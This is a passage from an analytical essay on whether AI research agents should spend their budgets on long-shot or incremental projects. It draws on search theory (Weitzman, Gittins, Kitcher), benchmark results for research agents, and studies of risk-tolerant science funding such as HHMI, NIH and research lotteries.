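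There is little direct evidence that people choose better. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a release from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which holds that human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions. This is the opinion of a body that represents mathematicians, not a test result. In one small comparison in Google DeepMind's essay, Co-Scientist's choices did better than an expert's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and chose two based on the literature and decades of experience. Neither showed any benefit in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the three drugs Co-Scientist chose blocked fibrosis. Five drugs are far too few to show who chooses better in general. Peltz had also already chosen the disease and the strategy of repurposing existing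 drugs, which is the part of the decision that this view would leave to people.

### Overloaded reviewers

Incremental work that takes little effort to produce can overwhelm the people who have to read it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server on which many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, and total submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

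In the August essay, Tao expected AI to generate proofs faster than people can verify them, write them up readably, referee them or work them into the settled theory of a field. A website that collects Erdős problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) mocked OpenAI for releasing a list of 700 obscure and barely readable results that might be true.

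Defenders of incremental work can reply that the problem is what people submit, not what agents work on. When Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 changes, nobody had to referee the 680 it discarded. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues put their work on 67 problems into one paper. An operator could publish a sweep of a thousand problems as a single dataset, with computer-checked formal proofs and a short note on the few results that matter. Tao thinks journals could also use AI to filter out submissions with missing attribution or inadequate verification, as long as human referees still make the final judgment.

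The reply is right about the first stages of the process, because bundling and automatic checks save reviewers a great deal of work. It is weaker on incentives. A researcher gains from each extra paper, while moderators and referees have to read it, so most researchers have little reason to hold back unless someone imposes a limit. The reply also does little to help mathematicians absorb the results. Even if all 700 results on a list are correct, somebody has to work out which ones matter. Tao thinks authors can help by writing carefully and describing their insights and false starts, but a community still accepts results slowly, and authors and their tools can't do that for it. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI may make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have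 similar ideas.

Long shots can overload reviewers too. Mathematicians were receiving a steady stream of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis long before AI. At the odds and checking times used above, a thousand long shots would take 10,000 hours to check if every failure looked like a success. But if the agents recognised and withheld their own failures, reviewers would see only ten results, which would take 100 hours to check and be worth 1,000. A thousand incremental projects would produce 800 correct results, which would take 800 hours to check and be worth 800. A shortage of reviewers therefore favours long shots if agents can filter out their own failures. Incremental work keeps its advantage where people can use a result, such as a code change that improves a model's score, without reading about it.

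## The case for letting evidence and the remaining budget set the split

An operator can also set no fixed ratio between long shots and incremental work. Whether the next attempt should be a long shot then depends on the results the agent already has, what it has learned from earlier attempts, and how many more its remaining budget allows. An agent with a month of computing left can reasonably try ideas that would make no sense on its last afternoon. Economists and philosophers worked out much of the theory decades before research agents existed, and several agents now follow rules of this kind.

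### Ranking projects by reservation value

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman imagined a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each box, like a research project, holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. Pandora opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, which is the payoff already in hand at which trying one more project just stops being worth its cost. Suppose the agent has a result worth *z*, and the next project costs *c* and pays an uncertain amount *X*. The project helps only if *X* turns out larger than *z*, and then it adds only the difference. Leaving aside any delay, the reservation value is the *z* at which the average gain equals the cost:

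*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

E is the average over all possible outcomes. If a project yields *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes *c* = *p*(*R* − *z*), so *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. The agent should try the project with the highest *z* next, and stop once its best result so far is above the *z* of every project left.

Here are a safe project and a long shot, with new numbers:

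| | Payoff | Chance of success | Cost | Net expected value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 8.75 |
| Long shot | 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 80 |

With money for one attempt, the agent should choose the safe project, because 7 is more than 4. Now suppose it has money for both, and only the better result counts. If it starts with the long shot, it gets 100 one time in twenty and stops there, since 100 is above 8.75. Otherwise it goes on to the safe project, which is worth 7. The average is

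−1 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 7 = 10.65

If the agent starts with the safe project, it should try the long shot next even after a success, because 10 is well below 80. It therefore always pays for both:

−2 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 10.60

Trying the long shot first is better by only 0.05, because one time in twenty the agent then doesn't have to spend anything on the safe project. A much worse mistake is to start with the safe project and stop if it yields the 10. An agent that tried the long shot only after the safe project failed would average 7.8.

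Weitzman's own example has the same pattern. A company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two technologies. The first costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second costs 20, takes two periods and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Judged alone, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7, yet the company does slightly better by developing the second one first (56.3 against 55.9). *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that in a similar case the searcher should open the riskier box after the safer one whatever the safer one contained, so opening the safer box first doesn't help with the next decision.

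The low end of a project's possible payoffs doesn't affect how early to try it, because the reason to try it now is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation", even if they probably won't provide the final answer.

This holds when projects have different payoffs. If the projects are different routes to the same payoff, such as several ways to prove one theorem, *R* is the same for all of them, and the agent should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of budget. An agent following the rule can therefore choose an ambitious problem and then start with the most promising method for solving it.

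### When the rule changes

The rule is exactly right only under strict conditions. The agent must know the odds of every project and how much effort each will take, and the projects must be independent, so that the agent learns nothing about one from the result of another. It tries one project at a time, spends all the effort a project requires before it learns anything, can always return to its best earlier result, and doesn't mind risk. It can also try as many projects as it likes. Weitzman admits that many of these assumptions are unrealistic and that the rule doesn't generalise easily, but expects something like it to remain part of any optimal search.

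The agent's estimate of the odds doesn't have to be exact. In the example, the long shot belongs ahead of the safe project as long as its true chance of success is above about 1.1%, so the agent could overestimate that chance fourfold and still rank the two correctly. But if the true chance is 1%, the long shot isn't worth trying.

The assumption that only the best result has value matters more. It holds for two designs for the same engine part, but the values of cures for two diseases add up, and so, roughly, do those of the small changes that a keep-or-discard loop accumulates. If both results keep their full value, the agent expects 7 + 4 = 11 in either order and has no reason to stop early. When its budget doesn't cover every project, it should rank them by net expected value per unit of budget used, which puts the safe project first. Weitzman also mentions an intermediate case, in which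 a modest project would bring in some income while the search goes on, so it may be best to do it first.

Limiting the number of attempts also changes the answer. Suppose there are many independent projects of both kinds and, again, only the best result counts. The table shows the average outcome after costs for an agent that has no results yet and chooses optimally after its first attempt.

| Attempts left | Start with a safe project | Start with a long shot |
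|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 11.20 | 10.65 |
| 3 | 14.70 | 14.64 |
| 4 | 17.93 | 17.97 |
| 5 | 20.98 | 21.07 |

The agent should start with a long shot if it has four or more attempts left, and with a safe project if it has three or fewer. Once it has a 10, it should use every later attempt on a long shot, including the last, because a second 10 adds nothing. An agent with ten attempts should therefore try up to seven long shots, then switch to safe projects if they all fail. If a safe project succeeds, the agent should use any remaining attempts on long shots.

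With ten attempts, this policy averages 34.4, compared with 32.1 for long shots alone and 8.75 for safe projects alone. With three attempts, it averages 14.7, compared with 11.4 for long shots and 8.7 for safe projects. Adjusting to the budget therefore helps most when the budget is small. An operator with a large budget loses little by simply preferring long shots, if the 5% chance of success is right and only the best result counts.

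### Projects that reveal their worth gradually

Pandora learns everything about a box as soon as she opens it, but a researcher usually learns about a project bit by bit. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved a version of this problem, usually described with slot machines. The player receives a payout and learns more about a machine each time they pull it. A machine's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per pull that would make the player indifferent between taking that payment from now on and playing the machine with the option to switch to the payment at any time. The player should always choose the machine with the highest index and update its index after each pull.

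If two machines have the same average so far, the one with fewer pulls has the higher index because, as in Manso's model, the player can repeat a success and abandon a failure. The index is closely related to a reservation value. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora’s Box, and Miller’s Model of Learning and Labor Market*, treats an ordinary job search as a slot machine with a single arm. The job seeker already knows the range of possible offers, so they only have to decide when to stop, which they do by setting a reservation price.

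The same reasoning applies to pilot studies. Suppose the agent can split its spending on the long shot into two halves of 0.5, and the first half shows that four out of five such projects are hopeless. Each remaining project has a one in four chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 5%, but the agent spends 0.6 on average instead of 1, and the reservation value rises from 80 to 88. After a good pilot it rises to 98, and after a bad one the agent drops the project. If the pilot revealed nothing, the reservation value would stay at 80. The case for following the evidence therefore depends on finding early tests that separate promising long shots from hopeless ones.

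Gittins's solution also requires that a project stay the same while the agent works on something else. Research projects often change in the meantime, since a better model can make a shelved problem solvable, as happened with the Erdős problems. The solution assumes an open-ended future in which later rewards count for steadily less, rather than a budget that runs out on a fixed date.

### Dividing many agents among approaches

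With many agents, the question is how to divide them between approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better odds, so every chemist uses them. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but the result is bad for the community, because only guesswork could have worked for this molecule and so nobody finds the structure.

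In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). The number *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. If *N* workers are available and at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Dividing the workers between the two methods is best when there are many workers, when extra workers on one method soon add little, or when the methods are about equally promising.

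Take ten agents and two approaches to a problem. Approach A is workable with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.1, independently of each other. Each agent on a workable approach succeeds with probability 0.3. If all ten work on A, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 48.6%

With eight on A and two on B, A has a 47.1% chance of success and B has a 5.1% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 49.8%, and no other split does better. Kitcher's formula gives about seven and three, because in that model a success on B can never duplicate a success on A.

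The gain is small with ten agents, but the chance of success can't rise above 50% however many agents work on A alone. With enough agents on both approaches, it reaches 55%. A large operator therefore has more reason than a small one to assign some agents to an approach that everyone considers inferior.

The operator could also run the ten agents one after another and give each the approach that looks better at that point. After seven failures on A, the chance that A is workable has fallen to 7.6%, so the eighth agent should try B. If that fails, the ninth should try A and the tenth B. This again gives eight attempts on A and two on B, but the operator doesn't have to set the ratio in advance and can stop at the first success.

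Copies of one model are less independent than this example assumes. In the extreme case, all the copies working on an approach succeed or fail together, so ten copies on A have a 15% chance of success, the same as one. Dividing them between A and B raises the chance to about 17.5%, as long as the model's blind spots on the two approaches are separate. This gain of 2.5 percentage points is about twice the gain with independent agents. An operator who runs a single model therefore has more to gain from telling agents to take different approaches, and running more copies might not produce that variety by itself.

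Kitcher shows that human scientists who only want a prize may spread out without being told to, because those using a crowded method have to share the odds with everyone else using it. This can bring the community close to the best division. But in the ten-agent example, an agent on crowded A has a 4.9% chance of winning, while one alone on B has 3%, so prize-seekers would all stay on A. An operator of AI agents can avoid this by assigning some of them to B.

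Some methods yield almost nothing until enough people work on them, so a lone scientist gains nothing by switching to one. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can help by moving the whole group. The equivalent for agents is to give a neglected approach a team and a substantial budget or leave it alone, because one agent in twenty might be too few to learn anything.

The operator also has to decide how much the agents should tell each other. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) reports simulations in which a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. Each simulated scientist uses the method that currently looks better and updates on the results that reach them. If the better method gets unlucky early results and everyone sees them, everyone drops it and nobody collects the data that would correct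 the mistake. When scientists see fewer of each other's results, some keep trying the better method, but the community takes longer to agree.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the analysis under other conditions and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, for example when there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the methods. It therefore concludes that cutting communication is poor general advice. Diversity can also last too long, since scientists who both hear little from others and hold very stubborn beliefs may never settle on the better method. Agents waste less effort when they know which attempts have failed. An operator might get most of the benefits of both diversity and communication by letting agents read a common log while requiring a few of them to stay with an unpopular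 approach for a fixed time.

### An agent that adjusts to its budget

In *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent's choices depend on its remaining budget. A language model writes research plans and a coding agent carries them out. Both draw on the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for. PrimeScientist keeps the plans in a tree, and at each step it either tests an untried plan or writes new variants of one it has tested.

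PrimeScientist chooses between branches at random, favoring those with higher average scores more strongly as the budget runs out. A branch's chance of being chosen is proportional to its average score raised to the power min(1/*r*, 10), where *r* is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.3. PrimeScientist picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, 80% with half the budget left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% in the last tenth.

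Like the searcher with few attempts left, PrimeScientist takes fewer risks as its budget shrinks. But Yu and colleagues judge each search by its single best score, so an agent that already has a good result can use its last attempt on a long shot without lowering its score. PrimeScientist is most cautious at that point, which may still be sensible if improving a strong plan is the most likely way to beat its best score.

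The formula also gives little weight to plans that will probably fail. An untested plan gets the score of the plan it came from, multiplied by the square root of the model's estimate of its promise, between 0 and 1. With an estimate of 0.04, a plan starts with a fifth of the weight of a tested branch that scores as well as its parent. When a quarter of the budget remains, its weight is about a six-hundredth of that branch's. The formula has no separate term for the size of the payoff if the plan works, which is what puts the long shot first under Weitzman's rule. PrimeScientist also drops a new plan if its first score is more than 0.05 below its parent branch's average, although ambitious ideas often start badly.

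Yu and colleagues tested PrimeScientist's selection rule by replacing it and keeping the rest of the system fixed. Over eight tasks, the original rule averaged 0.598. Always taking the best branch averaged 0.563, UCT (the kind of formula AIRA uses, with a bonus for rarely visited branches) averaged 0.551, and random choice 0.546. Each average comes from one search per task, and random choice beat PrimeScientist's rule on two of the eight.

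A second test, with a smaller model and two or three searches per task, compared the changing power with fixed ones. The changing power averaged 0.537, a fixed power of 10 averaged 0.507, a power of 0 (purely random choice) averaged 0.502, and a power of 3 averaged 0.452. If the balance between exploring and exploiting explained these scores, a power of 3 should probably not have done worse than both 0 and 10. Chance differences between searches may be as large as the effect the test was meant to measure.

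The comparison with the keep-or-discard loop is more informative. On twelve tasks that asked agents to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 to the loop's 0.702, a gain of 10.3%, and used about half as many attempts. Much of that gain comes from one task, without which the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. PrimeScientist also led on eight programming tasks and puzzles, 0.482 to 0.443, but only because the loop scored zero on one of them. The two systems were level on the other seven. When Yu and colleagues ran six of these tasks three times each with the smaller model, both systems averaged 0.436.

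PrimeScientist made fewer attempts in nearly every comparison, but it didn't necessarily use fewer tokens, since planning took 38% of them in the breakdown that Yu and colleagues give. Making fewer attempts is valuable if each one needs a laboratory or a long training run, and much less so if tokens are the main expense. Planning also needs a large enough budget to be worthwhile. On three tasks with 250,000 or 500,000 tokens, the simple loop tied with PrimeScientist or beat it every time. PrimeScientist led on one task at 750,000 tokens and on two at a million. An agent with a very small budget may do best to skip planning.

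### Do the tasks explain why a greedy loop did as well?

The FML-bench results seem at first to contradict the case for adaptive search. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, giving them all the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The average scores, which measure improvement over a baseline, were 0.192 for the keep-or-discard loop, 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2 (a tree search with four stages and a written memory) and 0.132 for AIRA (which uses UCT).

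The strongest predictor of an agent's final result was its best score so far, averaged over the whole run, with a correlation of 0.78. Part of that correlation is true by definition, since a run with a high final score will usually have a high average too. The time an agent took to first beat the baseline is a cleaner measure. Its correlation with the final result was −0.29, so agents that started improving sooner tended to finish somewhat higher. The variety of solutions an agent tried had no measurable relation to its result.

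If early results predict final ones, operators can use them to move effort between projects. But the prediction was weakest on the harder tasks, where it would matter most for long shots. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks by how easily the agents had found improvements. Among seven agents, including one designed after the main experiment, the keep-or-discard loop came first on the nine easier tasks but sixth on the nine where most changes failed. On the harder nine, the time of the first improvement was unrelated to the final result, and runs that made more of their gains in the second half tended to do better. A rule that cut off every project without early gains would have stopped some of the best runs.

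Zou and colleagues made that division after the fact, from the same agents' results, so it deserves some caution. It shows where the loop did badly but doesn't let an operator recognise such a task in advance. Their extra agent, AdaptiveSearch, tries to recognise one during the run. It starts as a keep-or-discard loop, and if its best score has barely moved for 50 experiments, it switches permanently to a search with up to three separate branches. Each branch must begin with a different kind of idea, not just a new setting for an old method.

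AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, higher than any of the six original agents, and came first on the harder tasks and second on the easier ones. But Zou and colleagues tested it on the same 18 tasks that had led to its design, and one of its settings used measurements from the earlier runs on each task, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

An automated search at the company Weco produced a similar policy. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code for eight days, keeping a change only if it raised the score on hidden tests. The original agent always built on its best solution. The final version chooses among five strategies, including a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, using a bandit formula that favors strategies that have done well or had few trials. Every five steps, it also develops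 the best solution so far under a different strategy. The final version did better than the original on four outside benchmarks.

This is close to letting evidence set the share of bold work, at least when the agent chooses experiments. But the rewrites also changed how it manages memory and handles errors, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes produced the gains. The outer process that found the policy was itself a keep-or-discard loop.

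The results for PrimeScientist and FML-bench conflict less than they seem to. On tasks that involved improving a program's score, PrimeScientist mostly tied with the keep-or-discard loop, much as tree search did on FML-bench. Its clearest lead came on research questions with several competing explanations, where following one line of work is more likely to miss the answer. The type of task is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but the tests differed in other ways too. Yu and colleagues counted planning tokens against the agents' budget, while Zou and colleagues counted only experiments. The two teams also used different language models.

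Neither test measures how well agents choose problems. Every agent had to use its whole budget on the task it received, so none could give up on a task and move to another. The tasks also leave little room for long shots. On FML-bench, each experiment had to finish within 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. PrimeScientist had its clearest lead on questions scored by agreement with published findings, where a correct but unpublished discovery would score nothing. A direct test would give an agent one budget for a list of problems that vary widely in difficulty and value, let it abandon any of them, and compare it with agents that had to split their effort in a fixed ratio.

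## Does risk-tolerant funding produce more discoveries?

Science funders have divided money between bold and cautious research for decades, and a few have deliberately tolerated failure in the hope of more discoveries. They fund people rather than AI agents, but their results can help test the case for long shots. If funders that tolerate failure get no more breakthroughs than those that don't, the argument from heavy tails is much weaker.

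### Howard Hughes investigators against NIH grantees

The best-known evidence that tolerance works comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied American biomedical scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient and looks for uncertain new projects more than for achievements, and scientists who lose the award still get two years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, relies on R01 grants. These pay for a specified project, and scientists must compete to renew them. HHMI's terms are close to the contract that Manso's theory recommends to encourage exploration.

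HHMI doesn't choose its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a fair comparison group. They compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from data such as earlier publications, funding and career age, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

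Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates are that an appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and their number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before. Their topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Azoulay and colleagues took the flops as a sign of riskier research, since a programme that merely picked brilliant people shouldn't produce more of them.

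But the number of flops rose no faster than the total number of papers. If the two estimates are comparable, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became hits rose by about 40%. Greater risk should raise both shares, so more money or better scientists would explain the pattern at least as well. Neither figure includes projects that failed completely, because they produced no papers.

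The blog Nintil doubts that the weighting made the two groups comparable. Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators already averaged 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. This is a smaller change than the headline figure suggests, although career totals include the earlier papers and so understate the change. The model used to predict appointments explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. HHMI interviews its candidates, and its judges may notice promise that doesn't show up in publication counts. Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers by past returns. Lucky and skilled managers have similar records at first, but the lucky ones then fall back to the average. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline, and Azoulay and colleagues don't explain why.

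The size of the effect also depends on the method. Azoulay and colleagues' simpler method gives 43% rather than 96%, and they acknowledge that the estimate of 96% is more exposed to bias from trends already under way. The keywords on investigators' papers were about 0.027 years (ten days) newer than those on the comparison group's papers, a difference Nintil calls negligible.

A gain of 43% would still be large, but tolerance for failure may not be its cause. HHMI reviews researchers leniently, but it also frees them from project plans and, by Nintil's figures, supports them for a median of 16 years at about $1 million a year. Nobody can tell from this comparison which of these matters. An operator who was more patient with agents but gave them no more computing would be copying only part of HHMI's approach.

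### What the same money would have bought

The HHMI study counts discoveries per scientist, but an operator with a fixed computing budget needs to know the number per dollar. Nintil also reviews an evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which gave 35 scientists unusual freedom for five years. The evaluation compared the award with ordinary grants both per scientist and per dollar. Ninety-four experts rated the Pioneers' most important papers well above those of R01 grantees with similar records and a little below those of HHMI investigators.

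The Pioneers lost much of this lead once the evaluators allowed for cost. A Pioneer award cost about twice as much as an average R01 grant, and the same money spent on a random set of R01 grants would have paid for about twice as many papers. Most of these random sets also received more citations in total.

The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those of the random grantees, so someone who cares only about the best results might still prefer the Pioneers. But that comparison did not adjust for cost, and twice as many papers also means twice as many chances of an exceptional one. The evaluation therefore supports funding for freedom and risk only if a few outstanding papers are worth more than a larger number of decent ones, and it may not support it even then.

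Funders also have trouble knowing how much difference their money makes. Of the applicants who failed to get a Pioneer award, 80% pursued their idea at least in part anyway, and 24% pursued it in full. An agent has no other funder, so if the operator withholds computing power, the project doesn't happen. Moving an agent's budget towards long shots should therefore change what gets done more than a grant programme does.

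### Whether bold projects repay their failures

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied the rewards of bold research across biomedicine. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals when they were studied in the same paper. A "repeat" project uses only known links. A "new" project adds at least one link between known chemicals, and a "jump" brings in a chemical nobody had studied before.

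Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These proportions barely changed, even though the number of untried links for every known one grew from 22 to 188.

Bolder papers were cited more on average, with 8.38 citations for a repeat, 11.00 for a new project and 12.90 for a jump. Their citation counts also varied more, so they were more likely to be either ignored or highly cited. Foster and colleagues used these averages to calculate how often a bold project must produce a paper to match a repeat's expected citations. A jump's chance of producing a paper must be at least 65% of a repeat's (8.38/12.90), and a new project's at least 76%. If repeats succeed 80% of the time, jumps must succeed about 52% of the time.

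Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that jumps succeed so often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra failures. This is a judgment, because failed projects leave no abstracts to count. If it is right, it applies to more than cautious scientists, because the calculation assumes someone who cares about average citations and doesn't mind risk. That describes an operator with a thousand agents quite well, so an operator who valued results by their citations would also tell the agents to repeat.

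The case for jumps has to rest on value that average citations don't capture. Winners of 137 scientific prizes, including the Nobel, made jumps more often than typical scientists, and the most-cited papers contained more of them. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists who jump are gambling on extraordinary impact. But a comparison with prize winners leaves out scientists who made the same gambles and won nothing. Jumps also bring only about 54% more citations, while the long shot in the report's first example was worth a hundred times as much as the incremental project. Either jumps are much milder gambles than that long shot, or citations greatly understate the value of the best jumps.

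A scientist can also take a risk by changing fields. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, a review by Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), describes the "pivot penalty" that Hill and colleagues (2025) documented. The further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new research has, and the penalty seems to have grown over time. This counts against funders simply pushing people into unfamiliar fields. The penalty could arise because newcomers know less or because readers in the new field give their work less attention, and these causes have different implications for agents.

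### How reviewers treat risky work

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether NIH reviewers avoid bold work and, if so, whether they avoid it more than is justified. The study covers 103,164 cycles of R01 grants from 1980 to 2015, each running from one competitive review to the next. NIH renewed about 45% of them.

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, using the papers that a grant produced before the renewal decision. The table gives differences in the renewal rate in percentage points, adjusted for the scientist, the institution and the grant.

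| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Safest tenth against the middle | Riskiest tenth against the middle | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | A paper that later authors cite without citing its sources | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Pairs of keywords that the scientist hadn't used in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
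| Standing out | Pairs of keywords that no other funded scientist in the same area used | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

In every row, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost, so reviewers may be rewarding safety more than they penalize risk. For disruption, the riskiest grants did better than the next riskiest.

Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are correlations. A grant with one famous paper and one ignored paper may reflect a daring plan or just uneven work. Scientists who never applied for renewal count as not renewed, and grants without any papers are missing from the data. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers shrank some of the gaps. But the data include only projects that NIH funded, and it may have already rejected the boldest proposals, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty could be larger.

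In the abstract of a revised version, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a scientist's advance choice to put effort into a project whose outcomes are more spread out or less well understood than those of the alternatives. They again find a penalty on all four measures. The new definition suits research agents because an operator can record what an agent chose, and what it passed over, before any result arrives. For the NIH grants, researchers still have to infer the choice from published papers.

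NIH renewed novel grants more often, by about as much as it penalised risky ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its papers used pairs of keywords that had first appeared anywhere in the medical literature within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty barely changed the penalty for risk, so reviewers can evidently like new ideas and still dislike uncertain ones.

Two cases from medicine show how an idea's novelty can differ from its risk. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, the idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could test it quite directly by looking for the bacterium in patients. Judah Folkman's idea that tumours depend on growing new blood vessels was so uncertain and hard to build on that for more than a decade few scientists worked on it. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that by then, follow-up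 work might no longer have counted as novel.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also argue that the penalty is probably too high. Reviewers should be most lenient where they know least, since an untested area or an unknown scientist may turn out far better than expected. Instead, most of the measures show a heavier penalty for new investigators and for more novel research. Among the grants that NIH did renew, the riskier ones generally went on to earn more citations in patents, which suggests reviewers had held them to a higher standard. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if risky grants vary more in value, those that meet any given standard will tend to exceed it by more, even when the standard is the same for everyone.

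### Panels, divided reviews and lotteries

Other funders seem to favor novelty less than NIH does when it renews grants. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the European Research Council, which the EU set up explicitly to fund high-risk, high-gain research. Its panels were less likely to select applicants with a record of highly novel papers. The bias was strongest against early-career applicants, though it did not affect those at top institutions. Early-career applicants who won grants did more novel work afterwards than those who were rejected, but partly because the rejected applicants moved to safer topics, perhaps to prepare their next application.

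The difference from NIH may arise because reviewers of a renewal can see papers that the novel work has already produced, while reviewers of a new application have to trust that it will produce them. The studies also measure novelty differently, which may account for part of the apparent conflict.

Reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation score each proposal independently, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. Feliciani and colleagues, whose study Franzoni and Veugelers summarise, found in the foundation's records that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the meetings, though, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score, budget and call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so their chances were about 7–9% lower in relative terms. The panel discussions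 apparently caused the gap, perhaps because a panel that has to agree settles on proposals nobody objects to.

Scoring forms can cause a similar loss before anyone meets. Suppose a reviewer thinks a project has a small chance of a breakthrough but must rate its impact with a single number from 1 to 6. The reviewer will probably give it a low number, as they would a project that is sure to achieve very little. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that the form then doesn't show that the reviewer saw a possible breakthrough. An agent that reduces each idea to one estimate of promise, as PrimeScientist does, loses the same information. Asking for the chance of success and its value separately would keep it.

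Disagreement between reviewers may also be informative. If every reviewer gives one proposal 6 out of 10, while half give another 9 and half give it 3, an agency that goes by the average treats the two as equal. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, gave active biomedical researchers a series of hypothetical funding choices and found that they preferred projects with divided reviews. The preference was strongest among those who knew most about the topic, and it weakened but didn't vanish when budgets were tight. Carson and colleagues estimate that following this preference would change marginal funding decisions for a tenth of projects. They didn't test whether divisive projects turn out better.

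Some funders now require less agreement among reviewers. A "golden ticket", for example, lets each panel member fund one proposal whatever the others think. Simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest that golden tickets, and in some cases partial lotteries, could reduce the penalty for novel work. But taking decisions away from panels isn't always enough to get much risky research funded. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once had a programme that let its own officers approve grants for risky research without outside review. The programme had notable successes, but the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

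Austria's national science fund uses a lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, which has run since 2019 and gives projects €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. A board first screens anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury decides which are good enough to fund, and a draw helps to pick the winners. Applicants know from the start that the fund accepts failure. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis that compared the programme with the fund's conventional grants. The lottery weakened the link between applicants' past citations and their success, and strengthened the link between success and interdisciplinary and novel work. Citations also varied significantly more among the projects it funded.

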